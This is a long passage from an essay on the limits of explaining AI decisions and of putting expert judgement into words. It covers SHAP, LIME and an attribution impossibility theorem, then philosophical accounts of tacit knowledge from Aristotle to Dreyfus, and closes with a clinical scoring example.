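An applicant who earns £30,000 scores 50 under either model, and the bank refuses her. Half of the bank's customers earn £20,000 and half earn £40,000. If SHAP uses these customers as the baseline, the average score is 40 under either model, so SHAP assigns her income +10 under both. Yet the rising model would approve her if she earned £35,000, and the falling model would approve her if she earned £25,000.

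The general theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. In a complete method, the shares and the baseline score add up to the model's output, which is Lundberg and Lee's condition. When the inputs do not interact, a linear method gives each input the share it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the case.

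This assumes that the input varies continuously around the case and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to behave in a given way inside that neighbourhood and differently outside it, as ordinary neural networks are. The earlier models f and g don't meet these assumptions because their inputs are yes-or-no.

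Now take any two behaviours that a user wants to tell apart, such as rising and falling, and any method of guessing between them from the attribution. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

where specificity is the chance of correctly recognising a rising model and sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognising a falling one, each in the worst case. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1. The proof resembles the bank example. Whatever a model does near the applicant, somebody can adjust its outputs further away until the attribution comes to any number they like. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but this is a mistake, since SHAP has both.

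The worst case may include models that no real training process would produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They then tested whether one could tell from the attributions if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient (the slope of the model's output at the case being explained) did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

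Anyone who can run the model can also get round the theorem easily, by changing the input and seeing what happens. By their calculation, about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten inputs of a fairly smooth model for sensitivity to small changes, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. A bank can do that many runs, but the applicant has only the +10. It correctly compares her with the bank's other customers, but she can't tell from it whether earning more would help.

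### When explanations disagree

Different attribution methods often produce different explanations of the same decision. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 would mean two methods ranked the inputs in the same order.

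The same paper points out that many of these methods compute different quantities, so we should expect them to disagree. SHAP's results for the loan applicant changed with the baseline and LIME's changed with the weights, but each result was correct for the quantity it measured. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to interactions and correlations among the inputs, and looks for groups of cases in which the methods do agree. However, *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that methods in close agreement can all be wrong.

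Attributions can also change when the method stays the same but the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies models that make the same predictions but get different SHAP attributions. Caraker and colleagues show that retraining a model can also change its attributions. Their example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. When the model is retrained 20 times with only the random starting point changed, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. They found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

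They also prove that no ranking can avoid the problem. If two equally good models differ in which of two inputs they rely on more, a ranking of those inputs must change between the models, be wrong about one of them, or declare a tie. They propose averaging the attributions over 25 or more retrained models, which makes the ranking stable. But if the bank used one particular model to refuse someone, the average may not be true of that model.

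The unstable rankings may all be faithful to their respective models. Their instability mainly undermines the inference from "this model relied most on income" to "income matters most for repaying a loan".

### False explanations that help

Philosophers of science have long known that a false account can help people understand something. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up no space and did not attract each other. No such molecules exist, but the law still helps a student understand why a sealed can bursts in a fire. Angela Potochnik discusses a model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, because this removes complications that would hide the benefit of returning favours.

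One defence of LIME treats it in the same way, as an idealised model of another model. A LIME fit is simple enough to grasp, gives no weight to inputs that hardly matter, and concentrates on small changes, which an applicant has some chance of making. On this view, LIME can give people real understanding even though it is sometimes wrong and calculates differently from the model it explains.

This is a good reply to the claim that only a perfectly faithful explanation will do. People may still be able to learn from an approximation even though, as Rudin's dilemma shows, it contains errors. But engineers know roughly where the gas law becomes inaccurate. The LIME fit to model f was close for the applicant it described and much worse for the applicant least like her. Someone who knows this can use the fit as an engineer uses the gas law, but the two weights alone don't reveal it. The disagreements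 between methods suggest that even developers often don't know these limits.

The defence is also weaker when an explanation is supposed to justify a decision. If the stated cause of a refusal wasn't the actual cause, the applicant has a legitimate complaint, even if the simplification was instructive.

### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a much stronger claim than Rudin. He argues by contradiction:

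1. Suppose that someone can fully explain a large language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set is equivalent to an expert system, a program made of if-then rules.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything that the language model does.
6. This contradicts the supposition.

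He concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that readable rules cannot capture.

The support for step 4 comes from the 1980s, when programmers interviewed experts and wrote down their rules, and the resulting programs failed outside narrow fields. This is evidence only about rules written by hand, but "expert system" in step 3 has to include every possible set of readable rules, including those nobody has written. Readable rules need not come from interviews with experts, since an algorithm found the CORELS rule lists in data. Those lists do a narrow job, though, so they don't show that rules could match a language model.

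Whether step 4 is true also depends on what "readable" means. A language model performs a finite number of steps, so in principle someone could write out all its arithmetic as rules, each as simple as "multiply these two numbers". If a set of rules is readable whenever each rule is, then this set is readable and matches the model exactly, so step 4 is false. If a set is readable only when a person can take in the whole of it, step 4 is very probably true. But the reason for thinking so is then that people can take in only so much, which is Rao's point, and the failures of the 1980s add little to it.

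Cheng denies that length is the obstacle. He discusses Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*, whose best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and the force of the blade, all of which depend on each other. Cheng thinks discrete rules can't capture such continuously coupled variables. However, mathematics often describes coupled variables, as in the one-line formula for model f with its interaction. Language models also run on digital computers, with numbers of limited precision. Cooks may still be unable to learn to cut from a page of equations, but that is a claim about how people learn.

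He also argues that a language model could not explain itself, and cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem limits what certain formal systems can prove, but it doesn't prevent a program from containing a complete description of itself. Writing a program that prints its own source code is a standard programming exercise. Experiments are needed to find out whether the reasons language models give for their answers are accurate.

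Even if all six steps were sound, the conclusion would not follow. They would show that readable rules cannot capture some of a language model's abilities, but not that these are exactly the valuable ones. Converting currencies and correcting spelling are also valuable, and people can write down rules for much of both.

The biggest problem is step 2, which treats explaining a system as replacing it with rules. Rudin's dilemma relies on a similar assumption. But Ribeiro and colleagues explained why their classifier labelled a post as atheist by pointing to the word "Posting", without having rules that could do the classifier's job. Cheng accepts that local and approximate explanations have scientific and safety value, and rules out only complete ones. That claim is probably true, since nobody is likely to grasp everything a language model does as a list of rules, but it places no particular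 limit on how much someone could state about a single judgement.

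## Can practical knowledge be put into statements?

To argue that some knowledge cannot be put into words, philosophers have used many examples of skilled people, including Cheng's butcher, a physician, a chess player, a swimmer and a cyclist. These arguments are easy to confuse because a person can put what she knows into words in more than one way. The nurse on the neonatal ward might state her reasons for testing this particular boy. She might state a general rule that picks out the same babies she would. Or she might try to tell a student enough for him to gain her ability. An argument that she can't do one of these may not show that she can't do the others.

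### Why rules need someone to apply them

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (fourth century BC), Aristotle describes practical wisdom (*phronesis*) as the ability to deliberate well about how to act. It requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths, because people always act in particular circumstances. Someone who knows only that chicken is healthy is more use to a patient than someone who knows that light meat is healthy but not which meats are light. Aristotle thinks young people can excel at geometry but not at practical wisdom, because knowledge of particulars takes years of experience.

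Everything so far can be put into words, since "chicken is a light meat" is a statement. Aristotle goes further when he discusses anger. He says it is hard to specify how long a person may stay angry, or how far he may go, before he deserves blame, and that such decisions rest with perception. He advises people to heed the unproved sayings of the old and experienced as much as proofs, because experience has given them an eye for what is right. That would be a reason to trust the nurse. But an unproved saying is still a statement, so his point is mostly about the limits of general rules.

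In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant argues that adding more rules can't remove those limits. He defines judgement as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. Any rules for doing this would themselves take judgement to apply. Suppose the ward's rule is to test any baby who looks seriously ill. To help new staff, the hospital adds that a baby looks seriously ill if he is grey and limp. Now they have to decide how grey a baby must be to count, and a colour chart would need a further rule about the lighting. Kant concludes that people can practise judgement but can't learn it from instruction. A physician may know the rules of medicine well enough to teach them and still blunder in applying them, because he lacks the talent or has seen too few cases.

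The regress proves that some judgement is always left over, but it doesn't prove that this judgement is large or difficult. Each of the hospital's extra rules replaces a harder decision with an easier one. Almost anybody can apply a final rule such as "test the baby if the thermometer reads 38 or more", although it may not pick out the babies who need testing.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, used a similar argument against "the intellectualist", who thinks that people act intelligently only when they consider propositions and use them to guide what they do. Ryle imagines a good chess player who tells a bad one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The bad player memorises them all but still plays badly, because he may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or may not see how to apply it.

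The same thing can happen in logic. Ryle borrows a puzzle from Lewis Carroll about a pupil who accepts the premises of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher gives him an extra premise, "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true". He accepts that too, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. More premises of this kind won't help, because he lacks the ability to get from premises to a conclusion.

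The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs one version of Ryle's main regress roughly as follows:

1. Whenever a person does something, she uses her knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something is knowing some proposition.
3. To use her knowledge of a proposition, she has to consider that proposition.
4. Considering a proposition is also doing something.

Together, these steps imply that she would have to consider a second proposition before the first, a third before the second, and so on, so she could never do anything. Ryle rejects step 2.

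Other steps look weaker. Step 1 is plausible only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy man who trips does not, and people often consider propositions without intending to. Carl Ginet objects to step 3 that someone leaving a room uses her knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, but she turns it automatically, without putting that knowledge into words even to herself. Ryle could reply that using knowledge always takes further know-how, whether or not anyone considers a proposition. But then using know-how would presumably take further know-how too, and his own account would lead to a regress.

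Some philosophers have tried to revive the regress argument by starting from intelligent performances instead of intentional ones. Picking the maxim that suits the situation seems intelligent even when it is unintentional, so it may need know-how too. Still, the argument works best against the idea that experts must recite instructions to themselves before acting, and some scholars think Ryle meant to show only that.

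Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, states the argument in terms of written instructions. To follow them, a person may need to know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If every skill required instructions, following instructions would itself require instructions, without end, so people must be able to exercise some skills without any. But these skills might all be very basic, such as telling grey from pink, and the nurse might still be able to spell out her judgement in terms of them.

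Ryle himself did not think that expertise is beyond description. He says that experts can only show what they know, not tell us, but he also says that the reasons for a skilled person's actions can always be stated in principle. These claims are consistent if the reasons differ from the ability to act on them. He writes that "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed," meaning that people must be able to fish or cook well before anyone can write books about fishing and cookery.

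He adds that giving good advice takes abilities of its own, namely to abstract, to express and to impress. So the nurse may say only "he looks wrong" because she is bad at describing what she sees. If so, a more articulate colleague could describe it better.

### Can anyone write a code for kindness?

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who misunderstands an instruction that seems too simple to be poorly expressed. A teacher asks him to write the series that begins 2, 4, 6, 8. He does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he says he is going on in the same way. He may have understood the instruction as "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on". The teacher can rule this out with another explanation, but the pupil can misunderstand that one too. If following a rule always required an interpretation, any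 action could count as following it.

Wittgenstein answers that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this in what they do from case to case. They learn to do so through training in a shared custom. When asked why they follow the rule as they do, they eventually run out of justifications and can only say, "This is simply what I do."

But "add 2" is about as explicit as an instruction can be. If the argument applies even here, it shows that someone still has to know how to apply a statement, however clear it is, so it can't show that the nurse has some special knowledge that people doing arithmetic lack.

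In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) draws on Wittgenstein to argue that a kind person's reliable sensitivity to what situations require cannot be codified, meaning reduced to general principles from which her verdicts would follow. However carefully she drew up such a code, there would be cases where applying it mechanically struck her as wrong, even if she had not changed her mind about anything. Suppose her code includes "be honest with friends who ask your opinion". A friend who is about to give a wedding speech asks what she thinks of it, and criticizing it now seems wrong to her. She adds an exception for people who no longer have time to change anything. Then another friend asks her the same question a minute before his speech, which gives the wrong date for the wedding, and she thinks she should tell him.

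McDowell thinks it is a prejudice to give the common reply that she must have a more complicated rule at the back of her mind, or her verdicts would be arbitrary. His evidence is Wittgenstein's pupil. Even in arithmetic, people's confidence that they are going on correctly rests on shared training and responses, so consistency doesn't need an underlying formula to guarantee it. *Virtue and reason III* (2019), a course handout on McDowell's paper, relates this to hard cases. It describes a "deductive paradigm", on which anyone who ends an argument with "you just don't see it" has merely failed to find the right deduction. On that view, hard cases only test how clever people are. If some cases are hard in a deeper way, resolving them may not be a matter of applying rules correctly.

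This removes one reason to think a code must exist. It doesn't prove that there isn't one, and for "add 2" there clearly is. McDowell's argument also requires that the exceptions to any rules for kindness never run out. Anyone who has tried to write such rules will probably find this plausible, but every exception noticed so far could be added to the code, so it is hard to see how argument alone could settle the matter.

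A less ambitious code may also be possible. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed considerations that always count for or against an act, such as having made a promise or causing harm. He gave no formula for weighing them, and relied instead on Aristotle's remark about perception. Such a list could be complete without yielding verdicts. The kind person can also usually give her reasons for a particular verdict, for example that the truth would have humiliated her friend five minutes before his speech. McDowell does not dispute this, since he thinks her sensitivity consists in seeing which facts matter.

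### Facts that nobody can learn from a book

For a long time, most philosophers accepted Ryle's view that know-how is not a kind of know-that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenged it in 2001, partly on grounds of grammar. To know where the piano is, Mary must know a fact that answers "where is the piano?", and knowing who, when or what to do works in the same way. So to know how to swim, she must know a fact that answers "how could I swim?", which means there must be some way of swimming that she knows is a way for her to swim. Critics object that this argument relies too much on English. Russian, for instance, has a verb meaning "know how to" that is never followed by a question.

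A more basic objection is that such facts are too easy to learn. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner that he could swim that way too. The beginner believes her, so he now knows that this is a way for him to swim, but he would still sink if he tried it.

The intellectualists reply that the beginner doesn't grasp the fact in the right way. Someone can know that Hesperus is a planet without knowing that Phosphorus is, although both names refer to Venus, because she thinks of Venus differently under each name. Philosophers call these ways of thinking of a thing modes of presentation. The beginner thinks of the stroke as the one his instructor is pointing at, whereas a swimmer thinks of it under a practical mode of presentation, which is tied to doing it.

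This answer may only rename the problem. John Koethe suspects that practical modes of presentation already presuppose know-how, and Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that they don't solve the beginner's problem. Stanley has also considered doing without them, since perhaps the beginner knows only how he could swim after training, not how he could swim as he is now. Against this, the encyclopedia cites Glick's case of Mary, a good swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present physical state, but she would still drown.

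Carlotta Pavese gives a more detailed account of what a practical mode of presentation might be, comparing it to a computer program that breaks a task into the smallest operations a given system can carry out. On this account, a person who represents a stroke practically can already perform all its parts. That makes the idea less mysterious, but it also means that a listener who can't perform the parts won't acquire the knowledge by hearing them listed.

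The outcome of this dispute therefore matters little to anyone who wants the knowledge in words. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) accepts that people can't learn every fact by reading a book, because a description can't give them every way of thinking about a thing. He imagines a punch-drunk boxer who is still good at fighting left-handers but bad at describing how. The boxer can demonstrate his technique and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." He has put his knowledge into a true statement, but someone who hears it without seeing the demonstration learns almost nothing.

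Stanley and Williamson (2017) make the point more generally in *Skill*. They hold that knowing where to move a racket to return a serve has propositional content, but that nobody can explain it without indexicals, words such as "this", "here" and "now" that refer to different things on different occasions. In their view, a skill is a disposition to form knowledge of this kind as the situation calls for it. A good conversationalist, for example, knows at one moment that she should speak now and at another that she should stop. Hubert Dreyfus inferred that because experts do not follow general rules, they do not act on reasons. They reply that a reason can be specific to a single moment.

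They also imagine John, a brilliant neuroscientist, paralysed from birth, who has learned every proposition written in a perfected neuroscience. He grasps the propositions that enable him to ride a bicycle only after an operation allows him to move. Ryle would have described John differently but agreed that no amount of reading could have taught John to ride.

A piece of knowledge can be propositional and still be impossible to write down usefully. A nurse may know that a baby who looks like this is probably ill. If she says so at the cot, a doctor can see what "this" refers to, but a doctor who only reads the sentence in the notes cannot.

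### Attending from clues to a whole

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for knowledge that people have but can't fully put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he traces this to what people pay attention to. A person recognising a friend attends to the whole face. She relies on the shape of the nose and the distance between the eyes without attending to them, so she can't say how they helped her recognise the friend. In the same way, a blind man exploring a pavement with a stick feels the kerb at its tip and hardly notices the pressure on his palm.

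*Knowing your robot* (Héder, 2026) describes an example Polanyi took from his own medical training. A professor of radiology could not say explicitly what students should look for in X-rays of the lungs, and talked in terms that seemed vague. The students learned by looking at films while he named what was there. They then proved their skill on images whose diagnoses the staff had confirmed but not shared with them.

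Polanyi also thought that attending to the clues can ruin a performance. A pianist who starts to think about her fingers may have to stop. Héder makes the general claim that a performance would fall apart if we investigated and reflected on all its elements. But the problem is doing both at once. Someone could still film the pianist and describe her fingers afterwards, and Polanyi accepted that studying the parts can improve a performance once the performer stops attending to them again. One of his examples even counts against the idea that tacit knowledge can't be put into words. Most swimmers keep some extra air in their lungs to float better, and few of them notice that they do it, but Polanyi could describe it in one sentence.

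Polanyi has a better argument about faces. A witness can convey a good deal about a face by choosing a nose, a mouth and other features from a police collection of pictures. Polanyi replies that she can't say how she matches the pictures to the face she remembers. This is Kant's regress again, with pictures in place of rules. It shows that the witness relies on an ability she hasn't described, but the police can still get a useful picture.

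### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks people have used "tacit" for things that have little in common. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divides tacit knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge could be stated but has not been. People may keep it secret, not realise that a listener lacks it, or never have noticed it themselves. Collins studied Western laboratories that had long failed to reproduce a Moscow group's measurements of how well sapphire crystals keep vibrating. They succeeded only after scientists from both sides had worked together. Some of what the visitors learned was easy to state once somebody saw that it mattered, such as how to grease the thread that held the crystal. The visual cue for sorting chicks that Biederman and Shiffrar taught in about a minute is also relational tacit knowledge,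 at least for the photographs they used.

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can state but that human bodies can't follow as instructions. Polanyi's rule for staying upright on a bicycle is that, for a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the correcting turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. At twice the speed, a rider should turn a quarter as sharply. The rule is true, but a rider who tried to calculate the turn would fall before she finished. Collins points out that she might manage it if bicycles fell much more slowly, as they would on a small asteroid. Machines with fast enough controls already ride bicycles.

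Stanley and Williamson report a similar case from cricket. Skilled batsmen predict where the ball will go partly from how the bowler's arm moves in relation to the hand, mainly after the front foot lands and before the ball is released. Researchers have described this cue in words, but the description is little help to a novice facing a ball at up to 160 kilometres an hour.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it. To ride in traffic, a cyclist needs to know when a driver has seen her and which gaps she may take, and this differs from city to city. Language is the main example, since what sounds natural or rude depends on how other speakers currently talk. Collins thinks that people acquire such knowledge only by living among those who have it, and that nobody knows how to make it explicit. A dictionary may make some of it explicit, but it is always a little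 out of date, and its readers rely on their grasp of current usage to understand the definitions.

The nurse probably has all of these kinds of knowledge. Her knowledge that the boy was greyer than yesterday was relational, because she said it as soon as the doctor asked. Her ability to recognise that shade of grey is closer to somatic knowledge, since a researcher might measure the shade but a student couldn't use the measurement to recognise it at a glance. Her knowledge of how worried to be before calling a doctor is partly collective, because it depends on what staff on this ward expect, which may change after a bad month.

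### Which knowledge is really unstatable?

The regress arguments of Kant, Ryle and Wittgenstein establish that no set of statements can replace the ability to apply them, and Polanyi's examples mostly support the same conclusion. The regress arguments don't identify anything that nobody can state, because they also apply to logic and arithmetic, where people can write down every rule and step. Collins's account of somatic knowledge adds that some true statements are useless as instructions.

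McDowell's argument and Collins's account of collective knowledge go further, because they concern what a person would have to state. If they are right, nobody could finish a general rule that yields all of a good judge's verdicts. I find no proof of this in either, but it seems likely for kindness and for language. Experimenters can measure how much of a panel's judgement a written list of criteria misses. Even if nobody can finish the general rule, a person could still state the reasons for one verdict well.

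How a thing looks, sounds or feels is the best candidate for something that words alone can't convey, even about a single case. Wittgenstein compares knowing the height of Mont Blanc with knowing how a clarinet sounds. It would be odd to know the height and be unable to say it, but not to recognise a clarinet and be unable to describe its sound well enough for a stranger to recognise it. The nurse can give her reasons, that the boy is grey and limp, but she has to take the doctor to the cot to show which grey she means.

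## Does judgement depend on a situation and a body?

The nurse takes the doctor to the cot because "grey" is too vague a description away from it. Some philosophers and social scientists think her judgement depends just as much on being there. On their view, people judge well by dealing with the situation in front of them, with a body that has learned how, and a longer list of facts about the boy could not replace the situation or the trained body.

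### Plans as maps

In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) compares two ways of sailing. A European navigator charts a course in advance and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to the island at any moment, but he can't describe his course.

Suchman, an anthropologist then working at Xerox, argues that the European navigator also responds to circumstances, even though he can show people a plan that seems to explain his steering. She treats a plan as a resource for thinking about action, much like a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the detail because the traveller will see it for herself as she compares the map with the ground.

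AI researchers had often treated plans as if they controlled action. Shakey, a robot that a Stanford institute began building in the mid-1960s, had one program that planned a series of moves and another that monitored them. The monitoring program treated each completed step as having moved the robot as intended. It added a margin of error each time and turned on a camera to check Shakey's position only when the total grew large enough.

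Suchman also doubts that the reasons people give after acting were in their minds beforehand. A man who dashes out of his office will agree, if asked, that he believed the floor continued beyond the door, but he probably had no such thought before then. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to write down a short conversation and, beside it, everything the speakers had understood by it. He kept asking for more precision, and the students eventually gave up because each clarification needed clarifying in turn.

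Listeners can also find reasons where there are none. In another of Garfinkel's exercises, students asked a counsellor yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, not knowing that his answers were random. Suchman reports that they took the answers as a deliberate course of advice, and explained away contradictions by supposing that the counsellor had learned more or changed his mind. People who read a machine's explanation may well do the same.

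None of this shows that plans have no effect, or settles what goes on in the brain. A traveller with a different map would take a different road, so the map is among the causes of her route, even though it leaves most of her steps open. As for the brain, Vera and Simon, in *Situated Action*, defended the older view that intelligence consists of processing symbols. Clancey, in another paper called *Situated Action*, replied that they had confused brain processes with the kind of symbols people read in a journal. This dispute matters less for explanation than it may seem, because even if the nurse's brain contains a detailed plan, she may not be able to report it.

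### When the same fact counts the other way

Situations may also affect which facts are reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a fact that counts in favour of something in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. If an object looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if someone has taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the object is blue. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against doing it, but may count in favour for somebody who wants to protest against the law.

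A score that gives each fact a fixed weight can't represent this. Suppose every object is either red or blue. Let r be 1 if the object looks red, and d be 1 if the observer has taken the drug.

| | Looks blue (r = 0) | Looks red (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No drug (d = 0) | It is blue | It is red |
| Drug (d = 1) | It is red | It is blue |

Suppose a score of the form a + br + cd classifies an object as red if the score is at least t. It classifies both red cases correctly only if a + b ≥ t and a + c ≥ t, which together imply 2a + b + c ≥ 2t. It classifies both blue cases correctly only if a < t and a + b + c < t, which together imply 2a + b + c < 2t. These two results contradict each other, so no choice of weights classifies all four cases correctly.

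However, a single interaction term solves the problem. The score r + d − 2rd is 1 whenever the object is red and 0 whenever it is blue. A rule with an exception also works: "believe that the object has the colour it appears to have, unless you have taken the drug, in which case believe the opposite." So holism is no objection to formulas or rules in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports the same reply about moral principles, that a finite set of them might describe how reasons vary with context. Dancy answers that such principles would be true only by a "cosmic accident", but a rule that was correct by accident would still give a hospital or a bank the right verdicts.

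A more important question is whether the list of exceptions ever ends. A promise normally gives someone a reason to keep it, but perhaps not if the promised act is immoral or if she made the promise under threat. Dancy sees no obvious point at which this list must stop. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a handout for a philosophy seminar at Harvard, replies that it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions for any one of his cases. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to write rules, but people may be bad at thinking of conditions they have never met. For example, few people would think of the blood disorder that undermines the prediction about Huang and Grote's vegan patient.

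Dancy also replies by distinguishing a reason from an enabling condition, a fact that allows something else to be a reason. The promise counts in favour of the act, and the absence of threats only allows the promise to do so. Suppose that a model gives an act one point if someone promised to do it and no threats were made, and no points otherwise. Against a baseline with threats and no promise, SHAP assigns half a point to the promise and half to the absence of threats. On Dancy's view, this attribution would misdescribe the reasons even if the model's verdicts were always right.

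One could reply that the whole reason is "she promised freely", so there is nothing to divide. The choice between these descriptions may not affect any verdict, but it affects what an explanation should list.

Dancy also doubts that any formula describes how reasons combine into an overall verdict. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, objects that this makes it unclear what it means for a fact to count in favour of an act. The objection seems a serious problem for the strongest form of the view, but a more modest form still limits what explanations can convey. If an experienced judge knows only the various ways a fact can matter, she can infer from one case that it might matter in the next, but not that it must. An applicant who learns that having an older account helped him therefore can't assume that it would help his sister.

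### Skill that changes what people see

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty thought that skill changes how situations look to the skilled person. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, illustrates this with someone who learns her way around a city. On this account, she comes to see the streets differently, as places to turn or cross, rather than storing a description and consulting it. When she responds badly to a situation, she learns to distinguish it from others that used to look the same, and so responds better. Merleau-Ponty called this feedback between a body and its surroundings the "intentional arc". On a neonatal ward, a nurse might see that a baby needs a blood test when a student sees only that the baby is asleep.

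Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart turned this into an account of how adults learn, which Stuart summarises in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004). A novice starts with rules for acting on features that she can recognise without experience. A learner driver, for instance, may have to change gear whenever the speedometer reaches a certain number. With practice she starts to use the sound of the engine, which is harder to define. Later she picks out what matters in a whole situation, and eventually she just changes gear. If someone then asks for her rules, she may recite the ones from her first lessons, which she stopped using years ago.

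This plausibly describes how expertise feels, but it is weaker evidence about how expertise works. A driver who isn't aware of following rules may still have something like a rule at work in her brain. But she can't report it, and that is enough to limit what she can explain.

Hubert Dreyfus used these ideas to argue that the AI of his time could not succeed. A program with millions of facts about the world still has to find the few that are relevant. Marvin Minsky, who led MIT's AI laboratory, proposed storing the facts in "frames", each describing a typical situation such as a birthday party. But the program would then need a way to recognise that a situation was a birthday party, which would require another frame, and so on. This is much like Kant's regress of rules for applying rules.

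In Dreyfus's example of a bet on a horse race, the relevant facts are usually the horse's age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition. Occasionally it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. No one could list every such fact in advance, yet people recognise that a fact is relevant when they come across it. Dreyfus thinks they can do this because they have human needs, pains and ways of moving, so things already matter to them. He concludes that a machine could learn to act intelligently in our world only if it had a detailed model of a body very much like ours, and that no one has any chance of building such a model.

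In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgement, by which he means deliberation with a commitment to the world itself and to acting responsibly in it. Suppose that someone labels one baby's blood sample with another baby's name. A system that only reckons will process the results correctly but for the wrong baby. Someone who judges in Smith's sense cares whether the results are true of this baby, and will discard them if they are not.

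The sepsis software reaches verdicts that no rule settles, but it doesn't care about anything, so it lacks the commitment that Smith's much narrower sense of "judgement" requires. An accurate list of the factors in a decision does not reveal whether anybody had this commitment. But people can describe much of what it leads them to do, as when a doctor writes that she checked the label and repeated the test. Judgement in Smith's sense doesn't obviously require a human body.

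### Explanations that people can act on

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition to explainable AI in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*. They think researchers have been wrong to look for explanations inside the model. They consider a system explainable to the extent that it gives people ways to coordinate, check and repair what is going on. They call these ways "affordances", the psychologist James Gibson's term for the possibilities for action that an environment offers. Somebody who has used hammers sees a hammer as something to swing, and an entry on a form can similarly be something to change to see what happens.

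They also repeat Smith's warning about "inscription errors", in which researchers impose their own categories on a system and then mistake them for discoveries. They think circuit tracing, a method that groups a language model's internal features under labels people can understand, risks this error.

Their main example is an imaginary clinic that has to decide whether to fast-track patients with chest pain to a heart specialist. It uses this score:

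s = 1.0 (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 (elevated troponin) + 0.5 (aged over 65) − 1.0 (clear non-cardiac cause)

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Each item is 1 if true and 0 if not, and the clinic fast-tracks anyone who scores 2 or more. Priya, a nurse, has a patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG and no clear non-cardiac cause. The troponin result is pending, so she enters 0 for it. The score is 1.0 + 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.5, so the patient has to wait. When the result comes back elevated, she changes the entry to 1 and the score rises to 2.5, enough to fast-track the patient. Dana, the physician, asks why, and Priya answers, "ECG abnormal plus troponin elevated."

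The clinic later adds a chatbot. Given the same information, it recommends fast-tracking, cites the patient's age and ECG, and treats the troponin as uncertain. Dana asks exactly what would reverse the recommendation, and it says a normal troponin result and a less worrying ECG could. She then asks what would happen if only the troponin changed from elevated to normal. The chatbot says that depends on the overall picture, and that it would still lean towards fast-tracking because of age and ECG. When Priya enters the elevated result, the recommendation and the reasons shift, but the staff cannot check the shift against fixed factors.

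Pafla and colleagues think the score, unlike the chatbot, is explainable to the staff. With the score, anyone can change one entry, predict the effect and see whether it happens. The chatbot gives plausible reasons, but nothing guarantees that its recommendations will change in line with them.

However, the score is harder to read than it looks. The patient's age can never affect the decision. An abnormal ECG and elevated troponin reach 2 without it, and either of them alone reaches only 1.5 with it. If there is a clear non-cardiac cause, all the other items together still come to only 1.5. A reader of the weights would probably think that being over 65 takes a patient a quarter of the way to the specialist. But the staff could discover this mistake in a few minutes by changing the entry for age, which also supports the argument for things people can test.

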